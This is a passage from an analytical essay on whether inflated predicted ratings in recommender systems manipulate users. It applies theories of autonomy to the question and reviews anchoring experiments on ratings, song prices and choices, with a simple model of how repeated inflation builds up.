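Harry Frankfurt's test is whether a person endorses their own desire. People have desires about their desires, as when an addict craves a drug and wishes the craving would not move him. On Frankfurt's view, this addict isn't acting freely when he gives in, but an addict who doesn't object to his craving is acting freely, even if he couldn't resist it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted the idea as a model of autonomy, and Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory. For Cara, the test depends on her meta-preference, meaning her preference about her own preferences. If she is content to like film B as much as she does, that preference is her own, wherever it came from.

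Endorsing a desire could mean acknowledging it as part of oneself or approving of it, a distinction drawn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Acknowledgement seems too weak a test, since an addict can acknowledge his craving. Approval seems too strong, since people don't fully approve of many traits that are authentically theirs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later dropped the endorsement requirement and instead required the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. Cara has that capacity, but she has no reason to use it while she believes that the 4.5 is a real forecast.

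John Christman uses a preference's history to judge whether it is someone's own. Roughly, it is hers if she didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had been paying attention to it, as long as nothing was distorting her reflection. Suppose Cara learns that the forecast was 3.0, that the seller displayed 4.5 to sell the film, and that this made her like it half a star more. Most people would probably object. If she does, the extra liking is not her own by this test, even if she goes on enjoying the film. Researchers could run a version of the test by telling participants afterwards where a number came from and asking whether they accept its effect on them.

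The third test, which John Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend in one form, is responsiveness to reasons. A person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what she does. In the weighted average from earlier sections, a rise from 3.0 to 3.5 in response to a displayed 4.5 means that Cara gave the displayed number a weight of one-third. If she had enjoyed the film one star less, her rating would have been two-thirds of a star lower, so it still depends mainly on the film. But the seller would have displayed 4.5 however much she liked the film, so the other third of the weight is on a number unrelated to her taste. Her rating as a whole therefore passes the test, but the half star added by the display does not.

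### Where the tests disagree

The three tests give different results depending on what Cara thinks about her liking and its source:

| Cara's situation | Endorsement | History | Responsiveness to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inflated score raised her liking. She is content with it and wouldn't mind how it arose. | Passes | Passes | Added half star fails |
| An inflated score raised her liking. She is content with it but would object to how it arose. | Passes | Fails | Added half star fails |
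| An honest forecast of 4.5 raised her liking for a film she is ashamed to enjoy. | Fails | Passes | Passes |

Frankfurt's and Christman's theories differ over the viewer who is content with her liking but objects to its source. On Frankfurt's theory her taste is her own, so her complaint must be about the seller's conduct. Christman can say that the complaint is also about her taste, because she didn't agree to how it was formed. Christman's test seems better here. A couple can be glad they met and still object when they learn that the dating agency invented their compatibility score.

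However, the history test implies that the seller did not manipulate a viewer who wouldn't mind being lied to. This is odd, because he told her the same lie for the same reason as he told customers who would resent it.

A further problem with endorsement is that it may itself have been manipulated. If a service has been telling Cara for years that she loves thrillers, it may have shaped her approval of that love as much as the love itself. Asking whether she also approves of her approval raises the same problem again. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, Dworkin answers that a person's critical reflection must be free from manipulation, coercion and similar obstructions. That may be true, but the theory then can't define manipulation, because we would need to know what counts as manipulation before we could tell whether someone's reflection was free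 from it. Theories of autonomy are therefore more useful for explaining why manipulation is wrong than for identifying it.

### The quarrel over advertising

Philosophers and economists had much the same dispute about advertising. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one moment and orange squash the next. He thought producers create both a product and the desire for it, which he called the dependence effect. If he is right, a company can't defend what it sells just by saying that people want it.

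Friedrich Hayek replied that culture also gives people their desires for music, art and knowledge. If desires that came from outside were not really ours, we would be left with little more than the desires for food, shelter and sex.

In *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), Arrington combines Hayek's point with Frankfurt's test. He imagines seeing a television commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a product for greying hair, and suddenly wanting to look young again. The commercial caused the desire, but he is happy to have it, so it is his own. But he disowns the desire for A-1 Steak Sauce that a maddeningly repetitive commercial gave him. Arrington thinks most desires people get from advertising are like the first. His main evidence is that he often buys the same product again without regret, and that when he stops, the desire has usually faded. He concludes that advertising seldom violates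 autonomy.

Arrington also answers David Braybrooke, who argued that consumers might want quite different things if they had better information and more options. Arrington finds this empty because we might not have any given desire if the world were different, just as nobody would want shelter in a tropical paradise.

In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, his 1987 reply to Arrington, Crisp argues that persuasive advertising overrides consumers' autonomy because it manipulates them without their knowledge and for no good reason. He also argues that it causes desires in a way that makes decision impossible, and he considers decision necessary for autonomy. His point about knowledge is a good one, because Arrington's satisfaction with his new hair colour doesn't show that he would accept how the commercial worked on him if he knew. The claim about decision seems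 too strong, at least for star ratings, since some participants in the joke experiment apparently ignored the numbers altogether.

### Which arguments apply to personal predictions

Hayek's reply applies just as well to recommender systems. If Cara loves silent films because a service once recommended one, her love of them can be as much her own as if her grandmother had taken her to see one.

Arrington's evidence from repeat purchases is much less useful here. Cara may stay with a service for years, but if she doesn't know that its scores are inflated, she has never had the chance to reject their effect on her. Buyers can at least recognise advertising. No buyer takes it as a factual claim that a Revlon colour comes "from east of the sun", one of Arrington's examples, whereas a personal score of 4.5 looks like the result of a calculation.

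Braybrooke's argument is stronger for predictions than for advertising. Arrington could fairly ask which of the countless facts about a product a consumer needs to know. But Cara is missing one fact, the forecast of 3.0, which the seller has already calculated and decided not to show her. We can ask what she would have wanted if she had seen it without imagining a very different world.

Arrington also describes a defence of advertising by the economist Philip Nelson, who argued that heavy advertising is informative even when its claims are empty. Nelson reasoned that advertising a bad product heavily doesn't pay, so the most advertised brands are more likely to be good buys, and people who choose them for silly reasons still get their money's worth. This defence depends on advertising being expensive, so it doesn't extend to inflated ratings. It costs a seller almost nothing to display a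 rating of 4.5 instead of 3.0, even for the worst film in the catalogue.

Another defender, Theodore Levitt of Harvard Business School, thought people pay partly for the embellishment. Someone who buys a cosmetic wants hope and adventure as well as a change of colour. Some viewers may likewise enjoy believing that they are about to see a wonderful film. But they also use the scores to choose between films, and an embellished score is worse for that purpose than no score at all.

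### Three ways recommenders may limit autonomy

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, apply theories of autonomy to recommender systems. They distinguish descriptive autonomy, the features that make someone self-governing, from normative autonomy, a person's right to be treated as self-governing. A company can violate the right without damaging the features. For example, users who are too experienced to fall for a website's misleading campaign still govern themselves, but the company has treated them as people to exploit.

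Bonicalzi and colleagues describe three ways in which recommenders may limit descriptive autonomy, one of which is manipulation and deception. A system may exploit people's cognitive weaknesses to make them act on motives they wouldn't have endorsed if they had had time to think. Bonicalzi and colleagues list anchoring among the effects that online nudges can easily exploit. They don't object to persuasion itself, since a suggestion that suits someone's interests can help her choose when she has too many options.

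Recommenders can also change how people see themselves. A system assigns users to categories, such as fans of a certain kind of music, and keeps recommending items that fit. A user may come to think of herself as that kind of fan even if the music never mattered much to her before. Displayed predictions are more likely to have this effect than ordinary advertising, because "we think you would give this 4.5 stars" describes the user as well as the film. If she believes it, she may conclude that she is someone who likes that sort of film. Bonicalzi and colleagues accept that a system could improve a user's self-knowledge in this way, because people often misjudge their own tastes, though the prediction would have to be honest.

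Bonicalzi and colleagues' remaining concern is that recommenders may harm people's knowledge and critical thinking. Most of this discussion is about news and social media and has little to do with film ratings, but it includes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated answer over a human one, especially when they conflict. A viewer with this bias would distrust her own impression whenever it differed from the displayed score. On MovieLens that would have been a mistake, since members' guesses predicted their later ratings better than the site's predictions did. Relying on others isn't always a failure of autonomy, though. Bonicalzi and colleagues point out that people who respond well to reasons often defer to experts.

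Their article is a philosophical analysis and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Its most useful contribution to the dispute over ratings is the distinction between the two kinds of autonomy, because it means a seller can wrong Cara even when the damage to her self-government is tiny.

### Wanted and unwanted changes of taste

Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that people sometimes want their tastes to change. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out on a lot of good food. Other people have guilty pleasures, such as a film they enjoy and wish they didn't. Ashton and Franklin argue that we can't tell manipulation from a welcome change unless we know about preferences like these.

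For example, suppose Cara would like to enjoy string quartets more and thinks she is too fond of true-crime series. She uses a service that recommends both, and her average ratings change as follows:

| | Before | After | The change Cara wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| String quartets | 2 stars | 3 stars | Up |
| True-crime series | 4 stars | 5 stars | Down |

Both ratings rose by one star, so the size of the change can't show which one Cara welcomes. A method that Ashton and Franklin criticise can't show this either. It penalises a system for shifting preferences "unnaturally", meaning in ways that random recommendations would not have. If random recommendations would have raised both ratings by 0.2 stars, the method penalises the system for the other 0.8 in each case. The penalty is the same whether the system helps Cara acquire a taste she wants or feeds one she is trying to lose.

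People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Cara would presumably be delighted if the service taught her to like quartets by choosing pieces that gradually trained her ear. If it had instead inflated the scores it gave quartets, she might welcome her new taste but still object to the method. Ashton and Franklin suggest that an outside party manipulates someone when it deliberately changes her preferences without her permission, and they don't think the manipulation has to be hidden.

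They propose that a system could tell users how a recommendation is likely to change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's contents. The system could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it has inferred that Cara loves 1970s musicals, she could say that she doesn't recognise this taste, and the system could treat the evidence for it as an anomaly.

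These proposals would be hard to carry out. A system would have to predict how a recommendation would affect a particular person, and people in the joke experiment differed greatly in how closely they followed the displayed numbers. Few people would read a consent request before every recommendation, since MovieLens members left nearly all of the site's questions about unseen films unanswered. It seems more realistic to ask people once, when they join, which tastes they would like to develop. Ashton and Franklin also admit that a system could get round the safeguard by changing people's meta-preferences.

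They make a good case that a company needs to know users' meta-preferences before it can tell whether a change of taste is welcome. But we can criticise a seller for misreporting its forecast without knowing whether Cara wants to like film B more. Even if she had been hoping to like it, she was asking the service for a prediction, and it used a sales tactic instead.

### Has Cara really lost control?

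The philosopher Sarah Buss denies that the wrongness of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she argues that manipulators don't take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually depend on it. The seller who displays 4.5 needs Cara to decide for herself to watch film B. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation. People manipulate and deceive each other constantly, often harmlessly, and she thinks romantic love may even require it.

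Defenders of the autonomy view can reply that making a choice isn't enough for self-government. Cara decided to watch a film she would probably love, and the seller used a false forecast to get her to watch something else. She chose her goal but didn't govern how she pursued it. They can add that an autonomous person might happily consent to some flattery from a suitor, but that is no reason to think she would consent to false forecasts from a seller.

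Buss is right, however, that manipulation doesn't always reduce autonomy overall. The encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her capacity for self-reflection and opens up new careers. The teacher arguably reduced the student's autonomy briefly but increased it in the long run. If we still think the teacher should have persuaded her honestly, the brief loss may explain why.

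Another objection is that half a star is trivial. Philosophers usually set the threshold for basic autonomy low enough that most adults meet it, and Cara still meets it after giving a film 3.5 instead of 3.0. But a loss of autonomy can also be local, affecting only one part of a person's life. An addicted smoker may be unable to control his smoking but govern the rest of his life well. Cara's loss is also local, though much smaller than the smoker's, because her own impression still carries two-thirds of the weight in her rating.

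The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that one inflated score takes away her control, though it may not succeed if she is exposed to such scores repeatedly. But it doesn't excuse the seller, because on the distinction that Bonicalzi and colleagues draw, he violated her right to make an informed decision as soon as he set out to mislead her, however little effect he had.

Finally, all tastes have outside causes. Cara didn't choose her parents, her friends or the films that happened to be showing when she was sixteen. Incompatibilist philosophers conclude that people aren't autonomous if their motives come entirely from such causes. If that is right, the inflated score is no worse for Cara's autonomy than her upbringing was, so autonomy can't explain what is wrong with the score.

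Most theories of autonomy can accept that everyone's tastes have outside causes. Cara might be pleased to learn that she loves musicals because her father used to sing them. She would probably not be pleased to learn that she likes film B because someone in sales typed in a higher number. Unlike her father's singing, the number was also presented as evidence about her taste. Other cases are less clear. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) discusses how people unconsciously alter their preferences to suit the options available. If a service has no silent films, Cara may gradually lose interest in them. She might object to that on learning of it, although nobody misled her and the service may just have been unable to afford the rights.

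### Cara's control in the five cases

An honest prediction of 3.0 usually leaves her in control on all three tests. It may lower her rating a little, but it is relevant evidence, and she would probably not mind learning how the service produced it. Some viewers would mind because they want to form their own opinion first, and the service can respect that by letting them turn predictions off.

If the prediction of 4.5 was a mistake, she may well want to revise her rating when she finds out. She can still accept the process, since anyone who uses forecasts expects some to be wrong. Even so, the prediction has made her opinion less responsive to the facts about her taste. So a small loss of control can happen without manipulation, which is another reason not to define manipulation as whatever reduces autonomy.

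The inflated prediction passes the endorsement test if the consumer is content with liking the item more, but it fails the history test if she would object to what caused the increase. It also makes part of her rating unresponsive to reasons. The seller has violated her normative autonomy whether or not she would object.

Disclosure affects the history test most. A viewer who reads a clear notice and keeps using the scores knows how they may be shaping her taste and hasn't resisted. But she may tolerate them only because every other service uses them too. Leaving the scores on when she could easily switch them off would be better evidence that she accepts their influence. The notice may not fully restore her responsiveness to reasons, since warnings removed only about half of the anchoring effect in the phone-book experiment.

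Learned inflation affects Cara's control as much as deliberate inflation does. The number is the same, it is equally unrelated to her taste, and she would probably be no happier to learn that a system had found it by maximising sales than that someone had chosen it deliberately. These theories can explain why she has grounds for complaint even before anyone at the company knows what the system is doing. Whether to call it manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires a manipulator, which theories of autonomy leave open.

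## Does the anchor change what people want, or only what they report?

The tests of Cara's control over her preferences relied on the assumption that seeing a 4.5 rating made her like film B half a star more. The rating experiments don't establish that, because the displayed rating may have changed only the number she reported, not how much she liked the film.

If the anchor changed only the rating Cara reports, the seller hasn't altered what she wants. Raz's complaint that manipulation perverts the way someone forms preferences would not apply, and Christman's history test would have no new preference to examine. The service would still record her taste wrongly and carry the error into its forecasts for other viewers. The seller would still have lied to her and, on Noggle's account, acted manipulatively, since Noggle judges the attempt. So whether her preference changed bears less on the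 seller's guilt than on whether the attempt worked. It also matters to those who defend displayed predictions as information, because someone who learns from a prediction changes her opinion and not just her answer.

"What people want" could mean how much Cara enjoyed the film while watching it, what she thinks of it now, what she would pay for it, or what she would choose next time. A displayed number might affect some of these but not others.

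### Four explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. Cara starts at 4.5, thinks this is too high, and moves down until she reaches a rating she can accept. If she would accept anything from 2.5 to 3.5, she stops at 3.5. If she started at 1.5, she would move up and stop at 2.5. She has the same opinion of the film in both cases, and the anchor only affects which end of her range she reports.

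The psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead. When Cara considers whether 4.5 could be right, she searches her memory for evidence that it is, and recalls the lead actor's best scene. She is still thinking of that scene, rather than the dull last half hour, when she gives her rating. On this account, her judgement of the film really does change, at least for the moment.

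Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor distorts how people use a rating scale. A rating of 3 stars looks generous to someone who has just seen a 1.5 and stingy to someone who has just seen a 4.5. In their account, the anchor changes how many stars a person gives but not the person's opinion.

The remaining possibility is that she treats the number as a hint about her own taste, as the defenders of displayed predictions say. These explanations make different predictions:

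| Explanation | Would a star rating change the price she offers? | Would it work if she knew it was random? | Would it change a later choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Not directly | Yes | No |
| Selective recall | Yes | Yes | Only if the one-sided memories last |
| Distorted scale | No | Yes | No |
| Hint | Yes | No | Yes, while she still believes it |

The entries are simplified, and more than one explanation could be true at once. For instance, someone might convert 4.5 stars into "a high price" and adjust from there.

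The timing result from the sitcom experiment showed that a number can move ratings without changing how much people enjoyed watching. But this first test can't distinguish between the four explanations, because all of them describe something that happens while a person is working out an answer. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the kind of number people see or the kind of answer they give.

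### Changing the display

Adomavicius and colleagues studied rating displays in 2019. If people anchor because they copy a number from the screen into their answer, a display in a different format should weaken the effect.

In the first experiment, people saw predicted ratings for jokes in one of seven formats and gave their own ratings as numbers. Some of the predictions had been raised or lowered by one star. The resulting gap in people's ratings was 0.80 stars when the prediction was shown as a precise number, 0.77 with a vaguer number, 0.67 with stars alone, 0.60 with stars and a number, 0.48 or 0.49 with graphics, and 0.45 with a simple two-way signal.

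Graphics therefore reduced the effect without removing it. But in this experiment a numerical display also matched the way people answered, so either the numbers themselves or the match could explain the difference. A second experiment varied the display and the answer separately, with these gaps between raised and lowered predictions:

| | Answer on a graphic | Answer as a number |
|---|---|---|
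| Graphic display | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Numerical display | 0.55 | 0.79 |

The gap averages about 0.75 stars when the formats match and 0.52 when they don't. After accounting for the match, whether the display was numerical made little difference. The match therefore explains roughly 0.22 stars, or three-tenths of the effect, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from nearly zero to 0.44.

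Viewers can easily read a bar that is four-fifths full as 4 out of 5. They could then start from that number and adjust, or let it change how generous a 3 seems. Mismatched formats therefore weaken the purely numerical explanations without ruling them out, so the other seven-tenths is not necessarily a change of opinion.

The effect of the two-way signal is harder to explain in those ways, since the signal gives no starting point on a five-point scale. But the effect was mostly downward. Compared with unaltered predictions, lowered ones reduced ratings by 0.32 stars, while raised ones increased them by only 0.10, which was not significant. Similarly, in the 2025 music experiment, a "dislike" cue moved ratings more than a "like" cue did. A thumbs-up may therefore do little for a seller who wants to inflate ratings.

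The hint explanation is also consistent with the small effect of the two-way signal. "You will like this" gives less information than "you would give this 4.5", so a sensible viewer should give it less weight.

### Average ratings, and lists without numbers

If people treat displayed numbers as evidence, a personal forecast should influence them more than an average of everyone's ratings, which is usually a poorer guide to one viewer's taste. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared the two in *Effects of Personalized Recommendations Versus Aggregate Ratings on Post-Consumption Preference Responses*. Each shifted people's ratings by a similar amount when shown alone. When both appeared, the combined effect was no larger, and people followed the personal forecast more than the average.

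The first finding counts against the hint explanation, because people would have given the average less weight if they were treating the numbers as hints. The last finding supports it, because people preferred the more relevant number once they could compare the two. Perhaps viewers know the difference between the numbers but don't think about it unless something on the screen reminds them.

The absence of a combined effect is also informative, though less than it seems. In the joke experiment with a slope of 0.35, people treated the prediction as about 0.54 times as precise as their own impression. If a personal forecast and an average were independent sources of that quality, together they would be 1.08 times as precise as that impression and deserve a weight of 1.08 / 2.08 = 0.52, so the pull should have grown by about half. But both come from other people's ratings, and someone who realised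 this would be right not to count the same evidence twice.

In their review, Adomavicius and colleagues describe a related experiment with lists of top recommendations. Lists that showed predicted ratings beside the items had the usual anchoring effect on people's later ratings. Lists without ratings had no discernible effect, even though being on such a list also suggests that the person will like the item. The result favours explanations that give the number itself a special role.

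This comparison differed slightly from the others, though, because the researchers couldn't sensibly recommend a "bottom ten". Instead, they compared lists labelled as recommendations with similar unlabelled lists. That tests only the upward effect, which was also the weaker one for the two-way signal. Still, the finding supports the earlier distinction between ranking films for Cara and showing her a number. A service can do the first without the second, and the ranking alone doesn't seem to distort her ratings.

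### What people will pay for a song

Changing the answer scale reveals more when people's answers cost them money. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three experiments asking a total of 169 college students what they would pay for digital songs. The students first rated at least 50 songs. Later they saw songs they didn't own, each with a rating from 1 to 5 stars that they believed was the system's prediction of how much they would like it, and named a price from 0 to 99 cents.

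The students could buy songs at prices they named, so unlike in a survey, offering too much could cost them money.

In the first experiment the displayed ratings were random. In the second they were real forecasts to which the researchers had added errors of up to 1.5 stars in either direction. In both, students could listen to 30-second samples but didn't have to. The third experiment went back to random ratings and made listening compulsory. The online appendix to *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* gives the increase in price for each extra star on the screen, holding constant the system's real forecast:

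| Experiment | Displayed rating | Listening | Extra cents per star | Approximate percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Optional | 3.6 | 18 |
| 2 | Real forecast with added error | Optional | 2.2 | 13 |
| 3 | Random | Compulsory | 2.0 | 10 |

The percentages come from a separate analysis of the logarithm of the price. Its coefficient for the first experiment is 0.163, which corresponds to an increase of about 18 per cent (e^0.163 ≈ 1.18).

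Published summaries give different figures for the same experiments. *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, the researchers' article for MIT Sloan Management Review, which Low (2018) reposted as *How Digital Recommendation Engines Shape Consumer Preferences*, gives 12 to 17 per cent for the first experiment, 10 to 13 for the second and 8 to 12 for the third. The Carlson School of Management gives 10 to 15 per cent overall, and the researchers' 2022 review gives "almost 20%", which fits only the first experiment. The effect is easier to interpret in cents. If the seller inflates a song's rating by 1.5 stars, the average buyer offers about 3 to 5 cents more for it.

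That is a small sum, but it looks larger next to the effect of taste. In the first experiment, students offered 6.3 cents more for a song when the system's real prediction of how much they would like it was one star higher. An invented extra star raised offers by more than half as much. In the third experiment, where students had heard every song, it raised them by about a quarter as much (2.0 cents against 8.5).

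The prices count against the two purely numerical explanations. A rating of 4.5 stars can't be a starting point for an answer in cents, and it shouldn't make 30 cents look generous or stingy. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude in their review that the effect can't require matching scales, and they seem to be right. The ratings must have changed how much the songs seemed to be worth.

### Did listening make a difference?

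The hint explanation fits the first two experiments well, since a student who hasn't heard a song has good reason to use a forecast of her own taste. The researchers make much the same point, and they designed the third experiment to test whether the effect would persist once people had heard what they were buying.

The effect survived compulsory listening. Their review says that the effects "persist unabated", which the data don't establish. The increase per star was 3.6 cents with optional listening and 2.0 with compulsory listening, a fall of more than two-fifths. The standard errors are 0.92 and 0.65, so the difference of about 1.6 cents has a standard error of √(0.92² + 0.65²) = 1.13 and isn't significant (t = 1.4). The data are consistent with anything from no reduction to a very large one. The screens also differed, with one song per page in the third experiment and several in the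 first two, where students could compare the songs' stars.

Buyers in the third experiment had also heard only a sample of each song. If the compulsory samples were as short as the optional ones, they lasted 30 seconds, and a buyer could still have learned something from a forecast about the rest of the song, or about whether she would tire of it if she played it for years. The third experiment is therefore a weaker test of fresh experience than the sitcom study, where people had watched at least 20 minutes.

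Each song had its own star rating, so the ratings made students offer more for one song than for another that they would otherwise have valued equally. This counts against a further objection a sceptic could raise, that a price is only another kind of report and that people may be as unsure how to put their liking for a song into cents as Ariely's students were with the unpleasant noise.

In their article for managers, the researchers suggest that people move from asking whether they like something to asking whether they should like it. If so, the anchor changes their opinion, which then changes the price they are willing to pay.

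### A market where the stars did nothing

If displayed ratings change opinions and prices, they should also change what people choose. Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) tested something close to this in *Songs of a Future Past* and found no such effect.

The 1,107 participants, nearly all university students in Italy and Albania, explored ten American hits from 1968 in a computer lab. Almost none of them knew the songs. They could listen as much as they liked and download up to two songs. Each song cost €0.99, and each participant had a budget of €1.98. The researchers used this money to buy the chosen songs and sent them to the participants as a gift.

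A control group of 290 people saw the songs in two rows of five, in random positions, with no other signals. A second group saw star ratings, and a third saw how many times the control group had downloaded each song. After their first download, a fourth group saw a box recommending another song that people with the same taste had chosen. The last group saw no ratings but had to scroll through a list of the songs, with the control group's favourites at the top.

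Stars, download counts and recommendations did not significantly affect any song's share of the downloads, but screen position did. The first slot in the two-row layout received up to 5 per cent more downloads than other slots, even though the song there was chosen at random. In the scrolling list, the top two songs together accounted for 45 per cent of all downloads.

In informal conversations afterwards, participants seemed well aware of the stars but unaware that a song's position had affected them. Antenore and colleagues offer this contrast only as a hypothesis. If it is right, it fits the view of Susser and colleagues that people can take account of influences they notice. It also suggests that someone looking for manipulation in a music shop should check the order of the songs before the stars.

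### Can both results be right?

Antenore and colleagues explain their result by attention. People look for shortcuts when they can't try everything, but these participants had only ten songs and spent nearly 17 minutes on average with them, so they could make up their own minds. In an earlier experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts, website visitors had 48 songs to choose from, and seeing download counts made the popular songs more dominant.

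This probably explains part of the difference. The joke experiments asked people for forty ratings in a row, and the system in the song-price study made forecasts for forty songs per student. But it doesn't explain the sitcom experiment, where people had just one episode to think about and the number still moved their ratings.

A more important difference is that the stars reflected real choices. The song that the control group had downloaded most got 5 stars, the next got 4.5, and so on down to half a star, so anyone who followed the ratings would choose what people like them were already choosing. Adomavicius and colleagues displayed ratings that were random or deliberately wrong, which is necessary to test whether people will follow a rating against their own taste.

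True stars could still have exaggerated the existing order by drawing people towards the favourite. The experiment would have detected this only if the effect was large enough. The stars group made about 280 downloads and the control group about 390. The researchers tested ten songs, so they used a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for each. With those numbers, a song with 15 per cent of the control group's downloads would have needed a share about 8 percentage points higher or lower in the stars group for the difference to be significant.

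The top and bottom songs were 4.5 stars apart. The slope for jokes, 0.35, would make the top song seem about 1.6 stars better relative to the bottom one, which should have been obvious in the downloads. The slope of 0.17 from the television study with real forecasts would give a change of under 0.8 stars, which the experiment might well have missed. So the result is good evidence against a strong effect on choices, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

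The groups may not have been comparable either. The control group had to finish first, because its downloads determined the stars. It was 52 per cent female, while the group that saw download counts was 29 per cent female. Men in both groups concentrated their downloads on fewer songs than women did, so the imbalance could have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one.

The signals also weren't personalized predicted ratings. The stars reflected popularity, and the recommendation box named a song without predicting a rating. The stars' being based on popularity probably matters less than it seems, because average and personalized ratings shifted people's own ratings of jokes about equally. The box's lack of a predicted rating fits the finding that recommendations without numbers don't change people's ratings.

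Finally, a choice is a coarser measure than a rating or a price. If Cara likes one song two stars more than another, a half-star shift won't change which one she chooses, though it would show up in a rating or a price. A small shift is likely to change her choice only when she likes two songs almost equally. A service with thousands of films has many more of these near-ties than a lab with ten songs.

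### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest that the anchor changes what people report. Ratings move towards displayed numbers in several formats, and this can happen without people enjoying anything more. Some of the movement, perhaps 30% in the joke study, depends on the match between the display and the answer, and is probably an artefact of how people use scales.

The evidence on prices is fairly good, but it comes from 169 students, one kind of cheap product and one research group. It is hard to reconcile with the view that the anchor affects only how people use the rating scale. It doesn't show how long buyers go on valuing a song more, or whether they play it more often.

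The evidence is weakest on whether anchors change what people choose. In the MovieLens field experiment, Aridor and colleagues found that recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, but the site showed genuine predictions before viewing and gave the recommended films a prominent place on the page. Antenore and colleagues found no effect of star ratings on what people chose after listening. Neither study tested whether anchoring someone's opinion with a false number changes what they do later.

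In the missing experiment, everyone would watch an episode of an unfamiliar show. Before rating it, a random third would see a prediction of 1.5 stars, a third would see 4.5 and a third would see nothing. A few weeks later, without showing a prediction or reminding people of their ratings, the researchers would offer each person a free evening's viewing, with a choice between more of that show and something else. If the anchor had changed only how people used the rating scale, the groups would give different ratings but later make the same choices. If it had changed their opinion for good, those who saw 4.5 would choose the show more often.

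Adomavicius and colleagues suggest in their review that researchers repeat the measurement after a day, three days, a week and a month. This would show how quickly the effect fades, but repeated ratings would still not separate people's opinions from how they use the scale, and people might remember the number they gave. Measuring a choice instead of a rating avoids both problems.

Recent work comes close in some respects. The 2025 music experiment measured how predictions affected enjoyment ratings and brain activity, but it collected the ratings right after each song. *You Know What You Will Like* follows MovieLens members over the months between a guess about a film and their rating of it. However, it assumes the anchoring effect found in the 2003 and 2013 experiments and doesn't assign displayed predictions at random. A site like MovieLens could combine the two approaches by altering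 a few predictions, with members' consent, and recording which sequels they watched.

The experiment would need to be much larger than earlier ones. Suppose 60 per cent of viewers shown the high number returned to the show, compared with 50 per cent of those shown the low number. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, whereas the sitcom study had about 30. This may be one reason researchers have used ratings so much more often, since ratings give a more precise measurement per person.

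Two additions would make the experiment more useful for the dispute about manipulation. Telling some viewers, before they rate the show, that their number was random would test the hint explanation. Other viewers could see the number without rating the show. If they later chose like the control group, and only viewers who had submitted ratings chose differently, that would suggest that giving the rating changed their minds, and that Cara came to believe a rating she had first overstated by half a star.

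## Do repetition and optimisation change the verdict?

The anchoring experiments ended once people had given their ratings. On a real service, users' ratings help produce the next predictions. Shifting a rating by half a star may be harmless once, but a system that learns from ratings it has influenced might amplify the shift. In their 2022 review, Adomavicius and colleagues left open whether such biases accumulate or systems correct themselves over time. Another worry is that a system trained to maximise viewing or sales over many months could do better by changing what people like.

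### When the influence builds up

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Cara watches a weekly comedy and would give every episode 3.0 stars if she saw no score. The service displays a forecast before each episode, and her rating afterwards becomes the forecast for the next one. She moves 0.35 of the way towards the displayed number, as people did on average in the joke experiment:

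rating = 0.65 × 3.0 + 0.35 × displayed number

Suppose the first forecast is 4.5 because of an honest error. She rates the episode 3.53, so the next forecast is only 0.53 stars too high, and her next rating is 0.18 stars too high. Now suppose the first forecast is correct, but the seller adds 1.5 stars to the forecast every week.

| Week | Excess in her rating after one honest error | Excess when the seller adds 1.5 every week |
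|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

The honest error fades because each round multiplies it by 0.35. The effect of the seller's inflation levels off at 0.35 × 1.5 / 0.65 = 0.81 stars, because Cara's own opinion still makes up 65 per cent of every rating. Repetition therefore increases the effect by about half. On a five-star scale the effect would be slightly smaller, since the displayed rating would reach the maximum of 5 in the second week and her rating would settle at 3.7. With the slope of 0.17 from the television study that used real forecasts, the effect would level off at 0.31 stars.

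Real systems don't rely only on the last rating, and this can make them slower to correct an error. If the service displayed the average of all Cara's ratings, and the first entry was 1.5 stars too high, the average would still be 0.37 stars too high after ten entries, compared with 0.15 if she ignored the displayed numbers. The pull of a displayed rating may also not stay proportional to its error. Zhang, Zhao and Lui, cited by Adomavicius and colleagues, conjectured that people move towards earlier ratings close to an item's real quality but away from ratings far from it. If that is right, a seller who inflated a score too much would lower people's ratings.

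The example also assumes that Cara's liking for the comedy stays at 3.0. Suppose instead that her liking changes to match the rating she gives. The honest error then raises it to 3.53 in the first week, where it stays. After that, the system forecasts 3.53 and she rates each episode 3.53, so the forecast looks perfect in the data. If the seller adds 1.5 stars every week, her liking rises to 3.53, 4.04, 4.38 and 4.60, and continues towards 5.

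That is an extreme assumption, because every new episode gives her another chance to notice that she is bored. But it shows why it matters whether anchors change people's opinions or only their answers. Small changes in opinion can add up to a large one with repetition, but if only the answers change, repetition soon stops adding anything.

### Cleaning up contaminated ratings

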